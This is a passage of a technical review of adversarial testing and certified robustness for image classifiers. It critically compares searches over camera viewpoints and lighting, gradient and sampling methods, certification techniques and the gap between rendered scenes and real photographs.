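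Classifiers trained on less data also scored lower under both examiners. After 200 steps with the Bayesian examiner, the probability was 49.79% for a ResNet34 trained on ten images per object and 10.92% for one trained on a single image per object. With the policy, the probabilities were 63.81% and 18.92%. Changing the order in which the policy chose its parameters made no visible difference to the weaknesses it found on a lamp.

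It may be unfair to count some of the failures against the classifiers. Shu and colleagues require that people could still name the object in every allowed scene, but they report no test with people. Their ranges include views from directly below, where barrels and bowls show similar round shapes. They attribute the poor results for these objects to that similarity, which might confuse a person as well.

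### CMA-Search: errors inside the training range

Some of the examiner's scenes may have been unlike anything in training. Madan, Pfister and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial examples within the training distribution*, designed CMA-Search to rule this out. They rendered about 0.5 million training images of ShapeNet objects in 11 categories, drawing every camera and light parameter at random from a known distribution. They gave all objects the same plain material and kept the background constant, so that the classifier could not use either as a clue to the label.

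Ten parameters describe the camera: three for its position, three for the point it looks at, three for which way is up and one for the width of its view. Each scene has one to four lights with 11 parameters each. The search works as follows:

1. Start from a new scene within the training ranges that the classifier labels correctly.
2. Use CMA-ES to draw candidates around the starting camera or light parameters, staying inside the training ranges.
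3. Render each candidate and stop as soon as the classifier gets one wrong.
4. Otherwise, move the cloud towards the candidates with the lowest probability for the right class.
5. Give up after 15 generations.

The researchers ran this on 20 correctly classified images at a time and averaged over ten repeats. The table lists the classifiers in order of their accuracy on random scenes. The changes are average distances from the starting scene, as a percentage of the parameters' range:

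| Classifier | Accuracy | Errors found by moving the camera | Camera change | Errors found by changing the light | Light change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT | 58% | 85% | 1.34% | 65% | 4.63% |
| DeiT | 63% | 85% | 1.27% | 51% | 4.54% |
| DeiT, distilled | 64% | 86% | 1.22% | 55% | 4.49% |
| ResNet18 | 75% | 71% | 1.83% | 42% | 6.52% |
| ResNet18, pretrained | 76% | 58% | 1.79% | 36% | 5.36% |
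| Truly shift-invariant network | 80% | 53% | 2.22% | 25% | 6.72% |
| Anti-aliased network | 82% | 45% | 2.32% | 40% | 7.03% |

The top three are transformers. The last two have designs that make them less sensitive to image shifts, but small camera movements still caused errors about half the time.

Much of what the camera search measures seems to be ordinary error, although Madan and colleagues read these results as a widespread problem hidden inside the training distribution. ResNet18 was right on only 75% of random scenes and ViT on only 58%. If a quarter of all scenes cause errors, 17 random draws would include at least one error 99% of the time, so it is not surprising that ResNet18 makes errors somewhere in the training range. In the table, the search's success rate also falls almost steadily as ordinary accuracy rises.

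Low accuracy only partly explains why the errors are so close. If all of a classifier's errors occurred in the nearest quarter of the camera distances, only about one correct scene in 40 would have an error within 1.83% of the range. For 71% of starting scenes to have errors nearby, the errors must be scattered in many places. This is consistent with the researchers' plots, in which the misclassified scenes showed no clear pattern across the camera parameters.

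Even when a search finds an error near a scene, errors may be rare among the nearby scenes. With the usual population of ten, a search makes 150 calls in 15 generations. If each nearby candidate had an independent 0.8% chance of causing an error, 150 random tries would find one about 70% of the time. Comparing CMA-Search with the same number of random scenes at the same distance would show how much the search contributes. The average changes in the table exclude failed searches, so they don't measure the typical distance from a correctly classified scene to an error.

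To explain these errors, Madan and colleagues favour the theory that, in data with many dimensions, most points lie close to the true boundary between two classes, so a slightly misplaced boundary produces errors near almost every point. Their strongest evidence comes from an artificial task with two classes of random points. Although the networks were over 99% accurate, CMA-Search found errors near almost every point unless the training set was extremely large, so low accuracy could not explain the result. Going from 20 to 100 dimensions multiplied the number of training points needed for robustness by almost 100. With 500 dimensions, even 10 million points were not enough.

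The theory is harder to apply to the rendered objects. A chair is still a chair from any angle, so moving the camera never crosses a true boundary between classes. Two classes might look alike from some angles, but people might misclassify those images too, and the researchers give no human accuracy for them. They acknowledge that the boundary between two object categories is hard to define for such images. The experiment is much stronger evidence that nearby errors exist than that the theory explains them.

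They also tried photographs, replacing the renderer with a network that generates slightly shifted views of an ImageNet picture. CMA-Search found misclassified views for both ResNet18 and CLIP. The researchers discarded blurry results but could not be sure that the remaining views lay within the training distribution.

### Combining sampling with gradient steps

Sampling can jump between distant parts of the parameter space, while gradients are good for improving a candidate locally. Venkatesh and colleagues combine the two in a method called alternating evolutionary sampling and descent. It draws candidates from a normal distribution, as CMA-ES does, and improves each one with a few steps of projected gradient descent. It then uses the candidates with the highest losses to update the distribution's centre and covariance. The method skips the gradient steps for parameters without useful gradients.

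The tests used rendered traffic signs of 56 kinds and a classifier with 95% accuracy on unaltered scenes. The search could change each parameter by up to 20% of its range. With seven parameters for the camera and the light's position, and a limit of 225 evaluations, the hybrid reduced accuracy to 46%, compared with 53% for CMA-ES alone and 60% for random sampling. With ten more parameters for the light's colours and the sign's shininess, accuracy fell to 20%, 32% and 38%, respectively.

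The hybrid's seven-point advantage over CMA-ES is less certain than it looks. The researchers set aside one scene configuration per sign for testing. If that means 56 test images, seven points is about four signs. The budget also counts a gradient step as one evaluation, although it needs a backward pass as well as a rendering. And 225 evaluations were far from enough to find the worst case. In the seven-parameter test, a grid search followed by gradient steps reduced accuracy to 27%, using about 15,300 evaluations per scene.

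Adversarial patches show more clearly why one might combine the two methods. The attacker pastes a small coloured square onto a photograph and chooses its colours and position. The loss has a gradient with respect to the colours but not the position, which is a whole number of pixels. With a patch of 4 by 4 pixels and about 50 evaluations, the hybrid reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 22%, compared with 52% for CMA-ES alone, which had to find the colours by sampling too.

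### Software for running the searches

*3DB* (Leclerc, Salman and colleagues, 2021) presents a general tool for such tests. The user supplies 3D objects, backgrounds and a classifier, then picks "controls", the changes the tool may make to the scene, such as rotation, zoom or a new texture. A search policy, which the user can also write, determines which combinations to render in Blender. The tool records every prediction and displays the results by object and by control.

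A worst-case search in 3DB needs only a different policy, but the paper mostly measures average accuracy under different conditions. For example, one experiment used a grid search over mixtures of water, milk and coffee in a mug, seen from angles that showed the inside. A ResNet-18 gave the same label for all the mixtures from only 20.7% of those viewpoints. It also usually recognised an orange at double zoom, but failed at that zoom against one sunlit mountain background. Testing zoom and background separately would have missed this failure.

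Rendering time can matter as much as the number of calls. One image with a complex background took 15 seconds to render, and 3DB reached about 100 images per second by spreading the work over many processor cores. A random or grid search can use all the cores at once because no candidate depends on another. Basic Bayesian optimisation needs each result before choosing the next candidate, so 500 steps at 15 seconds each take just over two hours however many machines are available. CMA-ES can render the images within each generation in parallel, but it must finish one generation before starting the next.

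*LychSim* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer tool built on Unreal Engine 5. Python commands place objects, move cameras and return the image with exact scene information, including how much of each object is hidden. The researchers used the tool to run an adversarial examiner against Segment Anything, a model that outlines objects in images. The examiner learned a normal distribution over camera positions on a sphere around the object, and its reward rose as the overlap between the model's outline and the true one fell. The paper shows examples of wrong outlines but gives no failure rate.

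LychSim also lets language models control the scene. In one demonstration, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemma 4 furnished rooms from written instructions and corrected some of their own mistakes, such as a vase floating in mid-air, though some objects still collided. The demonstration did not include a search for classifier failures. Such an agent could propose scenes that no fixed list of parameters covers, but a more elaborate search is not always worthwhile. *Where World Models Break* (2026), which searches for failures in models that predict how an environment will change, found its structured method most useful when the parameters were of different types and affected one another. Standard search remained competitive in simpler spaces.

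## Why do gradients succeed on pixels and often fail on poses?

A worst-case search can change the surface form or the underlying form, and it can follow gradients or do without them. The two choices are independent, so there are four combinations:

| | Follows gradients | Uses only outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the surface form | Projected gradient descent on pixel values | Square Attack on pixel values |
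| Changes the underlying form | Liu and colleagues' search over lighting | CMA-Search over camera positions |

Gradient searches do well on pixels and have a mixed record on scenes, even when correct derivatives are available.

### Ten random tries against 200 gradient steps

Engstrom and colleagues ran two more searches over the range covered by their grid of 775 rotations and shifts, described in the second section. One followed the gradient of the loss with respect to the angle and the two shifts, which was possible because their formula for moving the pixels is differentiable.

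The first-order search started from a random rotation and shift and took 200 steps of projected gradient descent, with a step size of 1% of each parameter's range. If every step moves a parameter by the full 1%, 200 steps could cross the range twice, so the search had enough room to move. The other search, "worst of 10", tried ten random combinations and kept the one on which the classifier did worst. The table gives the accuracy of ordinary networks:

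| Search | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (unaltered images) | 99.31% | 92.62% | 75.96% |
| One random transformation | 94.23% | 60.93% | 63.39% |
| First-order, 200 steps | 79.84% | 62.69% | 63.12% |
| Worst of 10 random tries | 73.32% | 20.13% | 47.83% |
| Grid of 775 | 26.02% | 2.80% | 31.42% |

Ten random tries lowered accuracy more than 200 gradient steps did on all three datasets, with a twentieth of the forward passes and no backward passes. On ImageNet, the 200 gradient steps lowered accuracy by only 0.27 percentage points more than a single random transformation did (second row). On CIFAR-10, they lowered it slightly less, perhaps because the gradient search reported its last candidate instead of the most damaging one.

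Rotating a photograph cuts off its corners, but this is not the main cause of the errors. New networks were trained on images with a black border wide enough to keep the whole picture in view, and the grid search still reduced their ImageNet accuracy from 73.60% to 15.38%.

The researchers also plotted which angles fooled the ImageNet classifiers for 50 random images. The bad angles usually formed several stretches with good angles in between. Most images failed on only a small share of the grid, but a sizeable minority failed on a fifth of it or more. Ten random tries have an 89% chance of catching a failure that covers a fifth of the range, and about a 10% chance if it covers 1%. This is why the worst-of-10 result falls between the results for a single try and the grid.

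### Thirty objects in random poses

Alcorn and colleagues compared methods for searching over the poses of 3D objects. They used 30 objects, mostly vehicles and street furniture, the best of about 100 3D models they had bought. Their classifier, Inception-v3, correctly labels 77.45% of ImageNet photographs. It also recognised 83.23% of renderings that showed the objects in ordinary views, from 12 directions at three distances.

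The median accuracy of 3.09% on random poses, given in the previous section, comes from a million poses per object under each of three lighting settings. Accuracy ranged from 0.29% for a jeep to 49.88% for an umbrella.

One objection to the 3.09% is that many of these pictures may be too hard for anyone. The sampled depths spanned 28 units, while the ordinary views went no farther than 8. At least 71% of the random poses were therefore farther away than any ordinary view, and at the far end an object covered at most 8% of the area it had covered at distance 8. Only the object's centre had to be in the frame, so the edge of the picture could cut off the rest. The correctly classified poses clustered near the camera, and the researchers call classifying an arbitrary pose "ill-posed". They don't report in what share of the random poses people could recognise the object.

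Their results for balls weaken this objection. They repeated the random sampling with five balls, which look much the same from every side. The error rates were 4%, 4% and 5% for three footballs, 47% for a volleyball and 48% for a table tennis ball. The wrong labels for the last two were often reasonable, such as "golf ball". If distance alone made objects unrecognisable, the footballs should have failed too, though a bold black and white pattern may stay recognisable at a small size better than a minibus does.

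The other result comes from changing one parameter at a time. For each object, the researchers took 100 poses that the classifier had got right and redrew a single parameter 100 times. These are the medians across objects:

| Parameter redrawn | Share of errors | Smallest change that caused an error |
|---|---|---|
| Horizontal position | 42% | 2 pixels |
| Vertical position | 49% | 4.5 pixels |
| Depth | 81% | 5.4% of the object's area in the image |
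| Yaw | 69% | 10.31° |
| Pitch | 83% | 8.02° |
| Roll | 81% | 9.17° |

Someone who recognises a fire engine would rarely fail to recognise it after it turns another 8 degrees. These small changes are therefore better evidence of real mistakes than the 3.09% figure, which does not separate real mistakes from pictures where the object may be unrecognisable.

AlexNet misclassified 99.9% of the poses that Inception-v3 had misclassified with high confidence, and ResNet-50 misclassified 99.4%. These rates are weak evidence of shared weaknesses, because AlexNet also misclassified 99.67% of random poses of the same objects. The test with YOLOv3, an object detector trained on different photographs, is more informative. For 13 objects that it normally handled well, YOLOv3 failed on 75.5% of the poses that had fooled Inception-v3, compared with 19% of a sample that Inception-v3 had classified correctly.

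### Searching for a particular wrong label

Alcorn and colleagues compared three methods of searching for poses that produce a specific wrong label, which is harder than finding any error. For each object, they targeted the 50 wrong labels that had come up most often in random sampling and made 50 attempts at each. Every method began with the 300 random poses described in the previous section and then ran for 100 iterations. The first method kept sampling at random, near the two most promising depths. The second followed gradients estimated by finite differences, and the third followed the approximate gradients of Kato and colleagues' differentiable renderer.

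| Method | Median share of attempts that hit the target | Median highest probability for the target |
|---|---|---|
| Random search | 78% | 0.29 |
| Finite differences | 92% | 0.41 |
| Renderer gradients | 32% | 0.22 |

The researchers warn that the last row is not directly comparable with the other two. The differentiable renderer is a separate program, so they had to match its lighting by eye and subdivide the objects' triangles beforehand. The target labels may also have put it at a disadvantage, because they were ones that came up often with the ordinary renderer. The researchers still think finite differences give better gradients. In preliminary tests of both methods on the differentiable renderer, finite differences were more stable and effective, but the researchers didn't publish those figures.

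The advantage of finite differences over random search also depends on whether they are compared per attempt or per rendering. One attempt took about 2,100 renderings with finite differences and about 400 with random search, so five random attempts would take slightly fewer renderings than one attempt with finite differences. For a target with the median hit rate, at least one of the five would succeed with probability 1 − 0.22⁵, or more than 99.9%. Random search was therefore probably at least as good at hitting a typical target for the same number of renderings.

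### Many small effects or a few large ones

A pixel attack can succeed with a fairly inaccurate gradient because it adds up many tiny effects. In the linear example of the first section, aligned signs moved the score by 4.7 and random ones by about 0.012. If only 60% of the signs are right, the score still moves by (0.60 − 0.40) × 4.7 = 0.94, almost 80 times as far as with random signs. The ball is also so small that the gradient at its centre remains a rough guide throughout.

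A search over poses has only a few derivatives, so one wrong sign can send it the wrong way. It also has to travel far beyond the distance over which a derivative is useful. As explained in the second section, the derivative at a sharp edge describes the change only until the edge has moved about one pixel. At 100 pixels from the centre of rotation, an edge moves that far after a turn of 0.57 degrees. Engstrom and colleagues' range of 60 degrees is about 105 times as wide.

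Over a larger change of pose, the value of a single pixel can rise and fall. In *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies*, Durand, Gariel and colleagues (2026) follow one pixel in a picture of a traffic sign while the camera turns through 10 degrees. The pixel changes from black to white and then to grey as different parts of the sign pass over it. The classifier's loss depends on thousands of pixels that change in this way, so it can rise and fall many times as the angle changes. In a pixel attack, the attacker sets each value directly, so only the classifier can make the loss uneven.

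The number of parameters is another plausible, though not proven, explanation. A gradient search over three parameters has few ways off a low peak in the loss, while with 150,528 it is more likely that some direction still leads upwards. The evidence fits this explanation. In Mądry and colleagues' experiment, 100,000 random starts led to peaks of nearly equal loss. Engstrom and colleagues found many low peaks when they plotted the loss against rotation and shift for a few random images.

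Their plots for MNIST had fewer peaks but large flat regions. Cross-entropy is nearly flat wherever the classifier is very confident in the right label. In a two-class problem, the slope of the loss with respect to the right label's score has size 1 − p, where p is that label's probability. When p is 0.5 the slope is 0.5, and when p is 0.9999 it is 0.0001, which is 5,000 times smaller. A search that takes steps in proportion to the slope will hardly move there.

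A simple example gives the same ranking of methods as the rotation experiment. Suppose the loss has ten equally wide peaks between −30 and 30 degrees, and the classifier fails only within the 3 degrees around the top of one peak. A gradient search from a random angle climbs whichever peak it starts on, so it finds the failure 10% of the time. A random try has a 5% chance of finding it, so ten tries find it 40% of the time. A grid with a point every 2 degrees always finds it. Ten gradient searches from random starting angles would succeed 65% of the time. Hybrid methods combine sampling with gradient steps for this reason.

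This also explains why gradients work well for some scene parameters. Before the camera's processing, light from different sources simply adds up, so pixel values change linearly with each of Liu and colleagues' 147 lighting coefficients, however large the change. A shape search moves thousands of corners, and their small effects on the shading can add up as they do in a pixel attack. Rotating a photograph changes the pixels but not the scene, yet it is as difficult for a gradient search as a change of pose. The number of parameters, the smoothness of their effects and the width of the allowed range seem to matter more than whether the search works on pixels or on a scene.

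### Wrong derivatives

Noisy renderer gradients are a separate problem from an uneven loss. In Engstrom and colleagues' experiment, the derivatives were correct, but the search failed because the loss had so many poor peaks and flat regions. In Alcorn and colleagues' experiment, finite differences hit the target in 92% of attempts and renderer gradients in 32%, although the losses were similarly uneven. The unevenness can't easily explain that gap, but inaccurate derivatives and the differences in set-up can.

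Alcorn and colleagues tried two remedies for the noise. They replaced the single rotation in each step with a chain of 50 rotations, each with its own gradient. This raised the success rate, and they used it for the 32% result. They also pointed six cameras at the object and followed the gradient from the best view, but this lowered the success rate from 44% to 23% for a bald eagle and from 15% to 4% for a tiger cat.

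A tester can tell the two problems apart by comparing the renderer's derivatives with finite differences at a few scenes. If they disagree, the renderer needs better derivatives, for example from edge sampling. If they agree and the search still fails, better derivatives won't help, and the tester needs more starting points or a search that doesn't use derivatives. Jain and colleagues may have had this second problem. Their gradient searches used edge sampling but did less damage than evenly spread rotations, though the ranges of angles differed.

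### When a search finds nothing

Engstrom and colleagues' results show that a weak search can greatly overstate robustness. The most extreme case is an MNIST network trained to resist pixel attacks, which classified 98.65% of unaltered digits correctly. Its accuracy was 81.23% on the rotations and shifts found by the first-order search, 51.18% on those found by worst of 10, and 1.20% on those found by the grid search.

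A weak search can also put classifiers in the wrong order:

| Network | First-order search | Grid |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ordinary | 79.84% | 26.02% |
| MNIST, trained against pixel attacks | 81.23% | 1.20% |
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 62.69% | 2.80% |
| CIFAR-10, trained against pixel attacks | 33.24% | 6.02% |

On both datasets, the network that looks better under the first-order search does worse under the grid search. A tester therefore cannot correct the first-order search's error by subtracting a constant.

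Pixel attacks can fail in a similar way because of gradient masking, the distortion of gradients mentioned in the first section. For example, the toy classifier from the third section rounds every pixel to 0 or 1. Suppose the tester allows changes of up to 0.6. An attacker can then turn any digit into any other by raising black pixels to 0.6, which rounds to white, and lowering white pixels to 0.4, which rounds to black. But a tiny change in a pixel doesn't change its rounded value, so the derivative is zero. A gradient search that starts from the original digit therefore stays there, and the classifier appears perfectly robust. Random processing of the input can also mask gradients by making them noisy, and extremely confident outputs can make them vanish.

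Rounding inside a classifier causes the same trouble as point sampling inside a renderer. The scene gradient combines the derivatives of both, so a fault in either spoils it. One warning sign is that a gradient-free search beats a gradient search that has full access to the network. But this sign doesn't identify the cause. Ten random tries beat the gradient search on Engstrom and colleagues' ordinary networks, which had no defence that could have masked the gradient.

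When no method finds a failure, random sampling has the advantage that its result still bounds the error rate. By the previous section's formula, 300 draws without an error show with 95% confidence that the classifier fails on less than 1% of the allowed scenes. A gradient search that finds nothing gives no such bound, because nobody knows which part of the range it would have reached. However, the bound applies only to the average error rate, and the worst case may lie in the remaining 1%.

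### From a grid to a proof

If the perturbation set is finite, every member can be tried, and a classifier that gets them all right is robust to that set. For example, shifting an MNIST digit by whole pixels, up to 3 in each direction, gives 7 × 7 = 49 versions to test. Shifting an ImageNet picture by up to 24 pixels gives 2,401.

Angles vary continuously, so a grid always leaves some untested. Engstrom and colleagues tested angles 2 degrees apart and ImageNet shifts 12 pixels apart. A finer grid might well have reduced accuracy below 31.42%.

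To rule out errors between the grid angles, a tester needs a limit on how fast the classifier's output can change with the angle, known as a Lipschitz bound. Suppose the score of the right label leads by at least 0.3 at every grid angle, and the lead can shrink by at most 0.2 per degree. If the grid angles are 2 degrees apart, every untested angle is within 1 degree of a tested one, so the lead is at least 0.1 everywhere and the classifier is right over the whole range. If the lead could shrink by 0.5 per degree, the grid angles would have to be less than 1.2 degrees apart. The limits that can be guaranteed for deep networks are usually so loose that the grid would have to be impossibly fine.

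### What certification guarantees

A certificate is a guarantee that no change within a stated set alters the classifier's answer. *TSS* (Li, Weber and colleagues, 2021) provides such guarantees for image transformations, including the first useful ones for ImageNet. It builds on randomized smoothing, which replaces a classifier with a smoothed version that labels many randomly altered copies of the image and returns the most common label. If one label is clearly the most common, a small shift of the image can't change the answer, because the altered copies before and after the shift are largely the same.

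With Gaussian noise on the pixels, this holds for every change with an ℓ2 size below

R = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B) ]

Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise, p_A is a lower limit on the winner's probability and p_B an upper limit on the runner-up's. Φ⁻¹ turns a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. With σ = 0.5, p_A = 0.9 and p_B = 0.1, R is 0.64.

A rotation usually changes the pixels by more than that, so Li and colleagues cover the range of rotations with many small balls:

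1. Rotate the image to a series of closely spaced angles.
2. At each angle, classify up to 10,000 noisy copies and compute R.
3. Calculate an upper limit M on the ℓ2 distance between any rotation in the range and the nearest one in the series.
4. If the right label wins at every angle and M is smaller than the smallest R, the image is certified.

For step 3 they use a second, finer grid and a Lipschitz bound. This is practical because the bound depends only on how fast a picture changes as it rotates, which follows from a formula, and not on the classifier. In one setting for CIFAR-10, they used 556 angles and a finer grid of 200 points between each pair of neighboring angles. The calculation took less than two seconds per image, and only the 556 rotated images needed classifying.

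Brightness is easier because two changes in a row equal one larger change, so the method can randomise the brightness itself instead of adding pixel noise. Rotation lacks this property because interpolation makes two 15-degree turns differ slightly from one 30-degree turn.

The ImageNet results come from 500 test images. The last two columns show accuracy under attacks that adapt to the classifier:

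| Allowed change | Certified accuracy | Smoothed classifier, attacked | Ordinary classifier, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, ±40% | 70.0% | 70.4% | 18.4% |
| Shift of up to 100 pixels | 50.0% | 69.2% | 46.2% |
| Rotation, ±30° | 30.4% | 37.8% | 37.0% |
| Scaling, ±30% | 26.4% | 36.4% | 49.8% |
| Rotation, ±30°, and brightness, ±20% | 26.8% | 36.8% | 21.2% |

An attack gives an upper limit on robust accuracy and a certificate gives a lower limit, so the smoothed classifier's true robust accuracy under rotation is between 30.4% and 37.8% on these images. But smoothing can substantially reduce ordinary accuracy. Under scaling, the ordinary classifier withstood the attacks better than the smoothed one, although it had no guarantee.

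The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier and within the stated range. It is statistical because the winning class's probability is estimated from a sample, and the researchers allow a 0.1% chance of error. Certifying one ImageNet picture took about 200 to 2,000 seconds.

### Certificates since TSS

Certificates of this kind require someone to specify the transformation in advance. *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations* (Niazi, Anani and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates natural variation from the data. The method finds the 500 training images closest to the input, works out the directions in which they differ, and adds noise only along those directions. At a noise level of 0.5, it certified 92% of 100 test images for a network that classifies faces as smiling or not smiling, compared with 45% for equal noise in all directions.

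The two percentages refer to regions of different sizes. Equal noise at that level swamps a picture, while the shaped noise is only as large as the differences between similar photographs, scaled by 0.5. The researchers hadn't retrained the network to cope with either kind of noise. The certificate also keeps the noise directions of the original image, whereas a system that received the altered image would look up new neighbours. Because the directions aren't labelled, a tester can't use the certificate to work out how many degrees of rotation are safe.

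Some applications need guarantees without a statistical margin. In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) want to verify networks that detect runways for landing aircraft. Their method covers rotation, scaling, shearing and shifts. For each pixel, it samples the value at several angles and fits one straight line below the samples and another above them. It then uses a Lipschitz bound to move the lines far enough apart that they also hold between the samples. A verifier, a program that calculates the possible outputs of a network for a whole set of inputs, uses these limits to calculate limits on the class scores. If the lowest possible score for the right class exceeds the highest possible score for every other class, the classifier is certified.

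The approach comes from an earlier tool, DeepG. Cohen and colleagues replaced its slow iterative calculations with formulas that suit graphics processors, making the tool up to 526 times faster. It can now certify networks on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, without special training.

Durand and colleagues extend this kind of proof to changes in the camera's position and orientation. For a flat surface such as a traffic sign or a runway, they derive a formula for each pixel's value given the camera's pose, then bound it in much the same way. The proof assumes that nothing hides the surface as the camera moves. If the camera only turns in place, the formula also holds for scenes that aren't flat, because turning doesn't uncover anything behind an object.

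A chair that rotates in depth hides some of its parts and reveals others, so it falls outside these assumptions. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) takes a step towards such scenes. It uses Gaussian splatting and computes bounds on every image that a camera could record over a continuous range of positions. A verifier would still have to carry those bounds through the classifier, and the looser they are, the fewer scenes it can certify.

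## Do failures found in rendered scenes occur in real photographs?

Most of the scene searches described so far produced rendered images. A rendered image differs from a photograph of the same scene, a difference called the reality gap. For example, the renderer may make a metal surface too dull or a shadow too sharp. A person may not notice such details, but a classifier's answer can depend on them.

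### How a search can exploit the renderer

A search for the highest loss tends to pick scenes where the renderer's errors raise the loss. Suppose that the loss on a rendering is the loss on a photograph of the same scene plus an independent error from the renderer. Across scenes, both follow bell curves, with a standard deviation of 0.4 for the photograph's loss and 0.2 for the renderer's error. The renderer's error averages zero over random scenes. But if a search tries 1,000 scenes and keeps the worst, the loss on that rendering will typically be about 1.45 above average, and about 0.29 of this will come from the renderer's error. If the two standard deviations were equal, the renderer's error would account for half of the excess. A renderer can therefore predict average accuracy well and still cause a worst-case search to overstate the loss on photographs.

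Some renderers can show effects that are hard to reproduce physically. In *3D Gaussian Splat Vulnerabilities*, for example, the colours change with the viewing direction, which ordinary paint can't do. A renderer can also lose the fine detail of an adversarial patch, according to *AdvScene*, and so hide a failure that would occur in a real photograph.

The easiest check is to render the scene again in a different program, as *MeshAdv* does. This check can't detect flaws that both renderings share, such as a 3D model with the wrong surface material. A tester can also render slightly different versions of the scene, since a failure that disappears when the camera moves slightly may come from a rendering error and will be hard to reproduce anyway. The most direct check is to rebuild the scene and photograph it. The tester should also rebuild and photograph some scenes that the classifier got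 right when they were rendered, because it may make mistakes on many of those photographs too.

### ViewFool's search for a range of viewpoints

Dong, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *ViewFool*, designed a search for misleading viewpoints that should survive the reality gap. They represent each object as a neural radiance field, or NeRF, a neural network trained on pictures of that object from known camera positions. The network takes a point in space and a viewing direction and returns a colour and a density. To render one pixel, the program follows the line of sight through it, evaluates the network at a series of points and adds up their colours:

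C = Σᵢ Tᵢ · (1 − exp(−τᵢδᵢ)) · cᵢ

Here cᵢ is the colour at point i, τᵢ the density, δᵢ the distance to the next point, and Tᵢ the share of light that nearer points let through. Training adjusts the network until its renderings match the pictures.

The scene parameters v are three angles and three shifts of the camera, each within a fixed range. Instead of one worst viewpoint, the search looks for a probability distribution p over viewpoints that maximises

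average of L(f(g(v)), y) + λ · H(p)

H(p) is the entropy, which grows as the distribution spreads out, and λ sets how much the entropy counts. Without the entropy term, the best distribution would put all its probability on the single viewpoint with the highest loss.

Suppose the search varies only one angle, and the loss is 6 within a stretch 1 degree wide and 5 within another stretch 30 degrees wide. The entropy of a uniform distribution over a stretch is the natural logarithm of its width, which is 0 for the narrow stretch and 3.4 for the wide one. With λ = 0.5, the narrow stretch scores 6 and the wide one scores 5 + 0.5 × 3.4 = 6.7, so the search selects the wide one.

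A wide range of viewpoints is more likely to fool the classifier on the real object for two reasons. The NeRF's errors differ from view to view, so they are unlikely to raise the loss across the range. And someone holding a camera can't match a computed position exactly, so nearby positions need to work as well. Dong and colleagues add that the entropy term helps the search escape poor local maxima of the loss. The first reason doesn't cover errors that persist across views, such as typewriter keys that the NeRF blurs from every side.

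In the experiments, λ was only 0.01, so doubling the spread of all six parameters adds about 0.04 to the objective. The entropy term therefore mainly affects the choice between regions with nearly equal loss, but it still raised the standard deviation of the yaw angle from 4.6 to 21.6 degrees.

NeRF rendering is differentiable, but backpropagating through it would have required more than 300 GB of graphics memory to store the intermediate results. A 400 by 400 image has 160,000 lines of sight, and the program evaluates the network at 128 points on each, or about 20 million times in total. Dong and colleagues therefore estimated gradients from the classifier's outputs on 50 sampled viewpoints at a time, using the score-function method of natural evolution strategies. On one graphics card, training the NeRF took about 6.5 hours per object and the search took 4.5 hours.

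Gaussian splatting would probably make direct gradients practical to compute today. *R-PGA* (2026) uses it to design misleading camouflage and describes a renderer that is differentiable and efficient.

### What the "real" images were

The main experiment used 100 3D models from BlenderKit, an online library. The researchers trained each NeRF on 100 pictures of the model, ran the search and then checked the centre of the final distribution in two ways. They classified the NeRF's rendering from that viewpoint and a reference image of the original 3D model from the same viewpoint. The table shows the share of objects misclassified when the search could both turn and shift the camera:

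| Classifier | Entropy term | NeRF rendering | Reference image |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | no | 96% | 87% |
| ResNet-50 | yes | 98% | 91% |
| ViT-B/16 | no | 91% | 77% |
| ViT-B/16 | yes | 92% | 88% |

The reference images that the paper calls "real" show digital models. The fall from 98% to 91% therefore measures how well the NeRF copied a 3D model, and gives no information about photographs.

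The evidence for the entropy term is modest. The researchers ran the experiment once. Each percentage point is one object, so the improvement from 87% to 91% is four objects, and the larger improvement for ViT-B/16 is 11. But when the search could only shift the camera, the entropy term widened the gap between NeRF and reference images, from 16 to 21 points for ResNet-50 and from 24 to 27 for ViT-B/16.

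ResNet-50 misclassified 54% of NeRF renderings from random viewpoints in the same ranges, compared with about 19% of ordinary views. The researchers don't say how often it misclassified the reference images from random viewpoints. That figure would show how much of the seven-point fall came from the search favouring the NeRF's errors.

Those errors were large enough that they could change a classifier's answer. The peak signal-to-noise ratio, which measures the quality of each NeRF, was below 30 decibels for 20 of the 100 objects. At 30 decibels, the root-mean-square error is about 8 parts in 255, which is also the usual limit on how much a pixel attack can change any one value. Random errors of that size rarely change a classifier's answer, but a search over many viewpoints can find one where they do. The adversarial viewpoints also fooled nine other classifiers between 60% and 90% of the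 time, but rendering errors could still be the cause, because all nine were tested on the same NeRF renderings.

Dong and colleagues limited the camera's range to keep the objects recognisable. They say that people can easily recognise the images from the adversarial viewpoints, but they report no test with people. Some of these images show objects upside down or from directly above.

### Eight physical objects

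In a separate experiment, Dong and colleagues took 100 phone pictures of each of eight objects, with white paper underneath to simplify the background. They trained the NeRFs on these pictures and ran the search against ResNet-50. They then filmed each object from around the viewpoint the search found and classified 100 frames of the video.

The classifier misidentified seven of the eight objects. It was wrong on every frame for a warplane, a school bus, a keyboard and a shoe, on 99% of frames for a French loaf, 95% for a pineapple and 81% for a second warplane. It classified every frame of the orange correctly, perhaps because an orange looks much the same from all sides. In a further test without the white paper, the search also found misleading viewpoints for all four objects: a chair, another keyboard, a street sign and a traffic light.

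The wrong labels give some idea of whether the same failure carried over. ResNet-50 labelled the bus a harmonica in both the rendering and the video. It labelled one of the warplanes a pinwheel in the rendering, but a chime, a go-kart or a mower in the video frames. The warplane's viewpoint was difficult in both the rendering and the video, but the mistakes were different. ResNet-50 labelled at least one frame of the keyboard "space bar", which some people would accept as correct.

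This is good evidence that such failures occur outside a renderer, but weaker evidence that the search was needed to find them. The 100 frames of each video show one object from nearly the same place, so the sample is closer to eight independent observations than to 800. The experiment also didn't test random viewpoints for comparison. If each object had a 54% chance of being misclassified from a random viewpoint, as the 3D models did, there would be about a 6% chance of at least seven of the eight being misclassified.

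### Rebuilding scenes from 3DB

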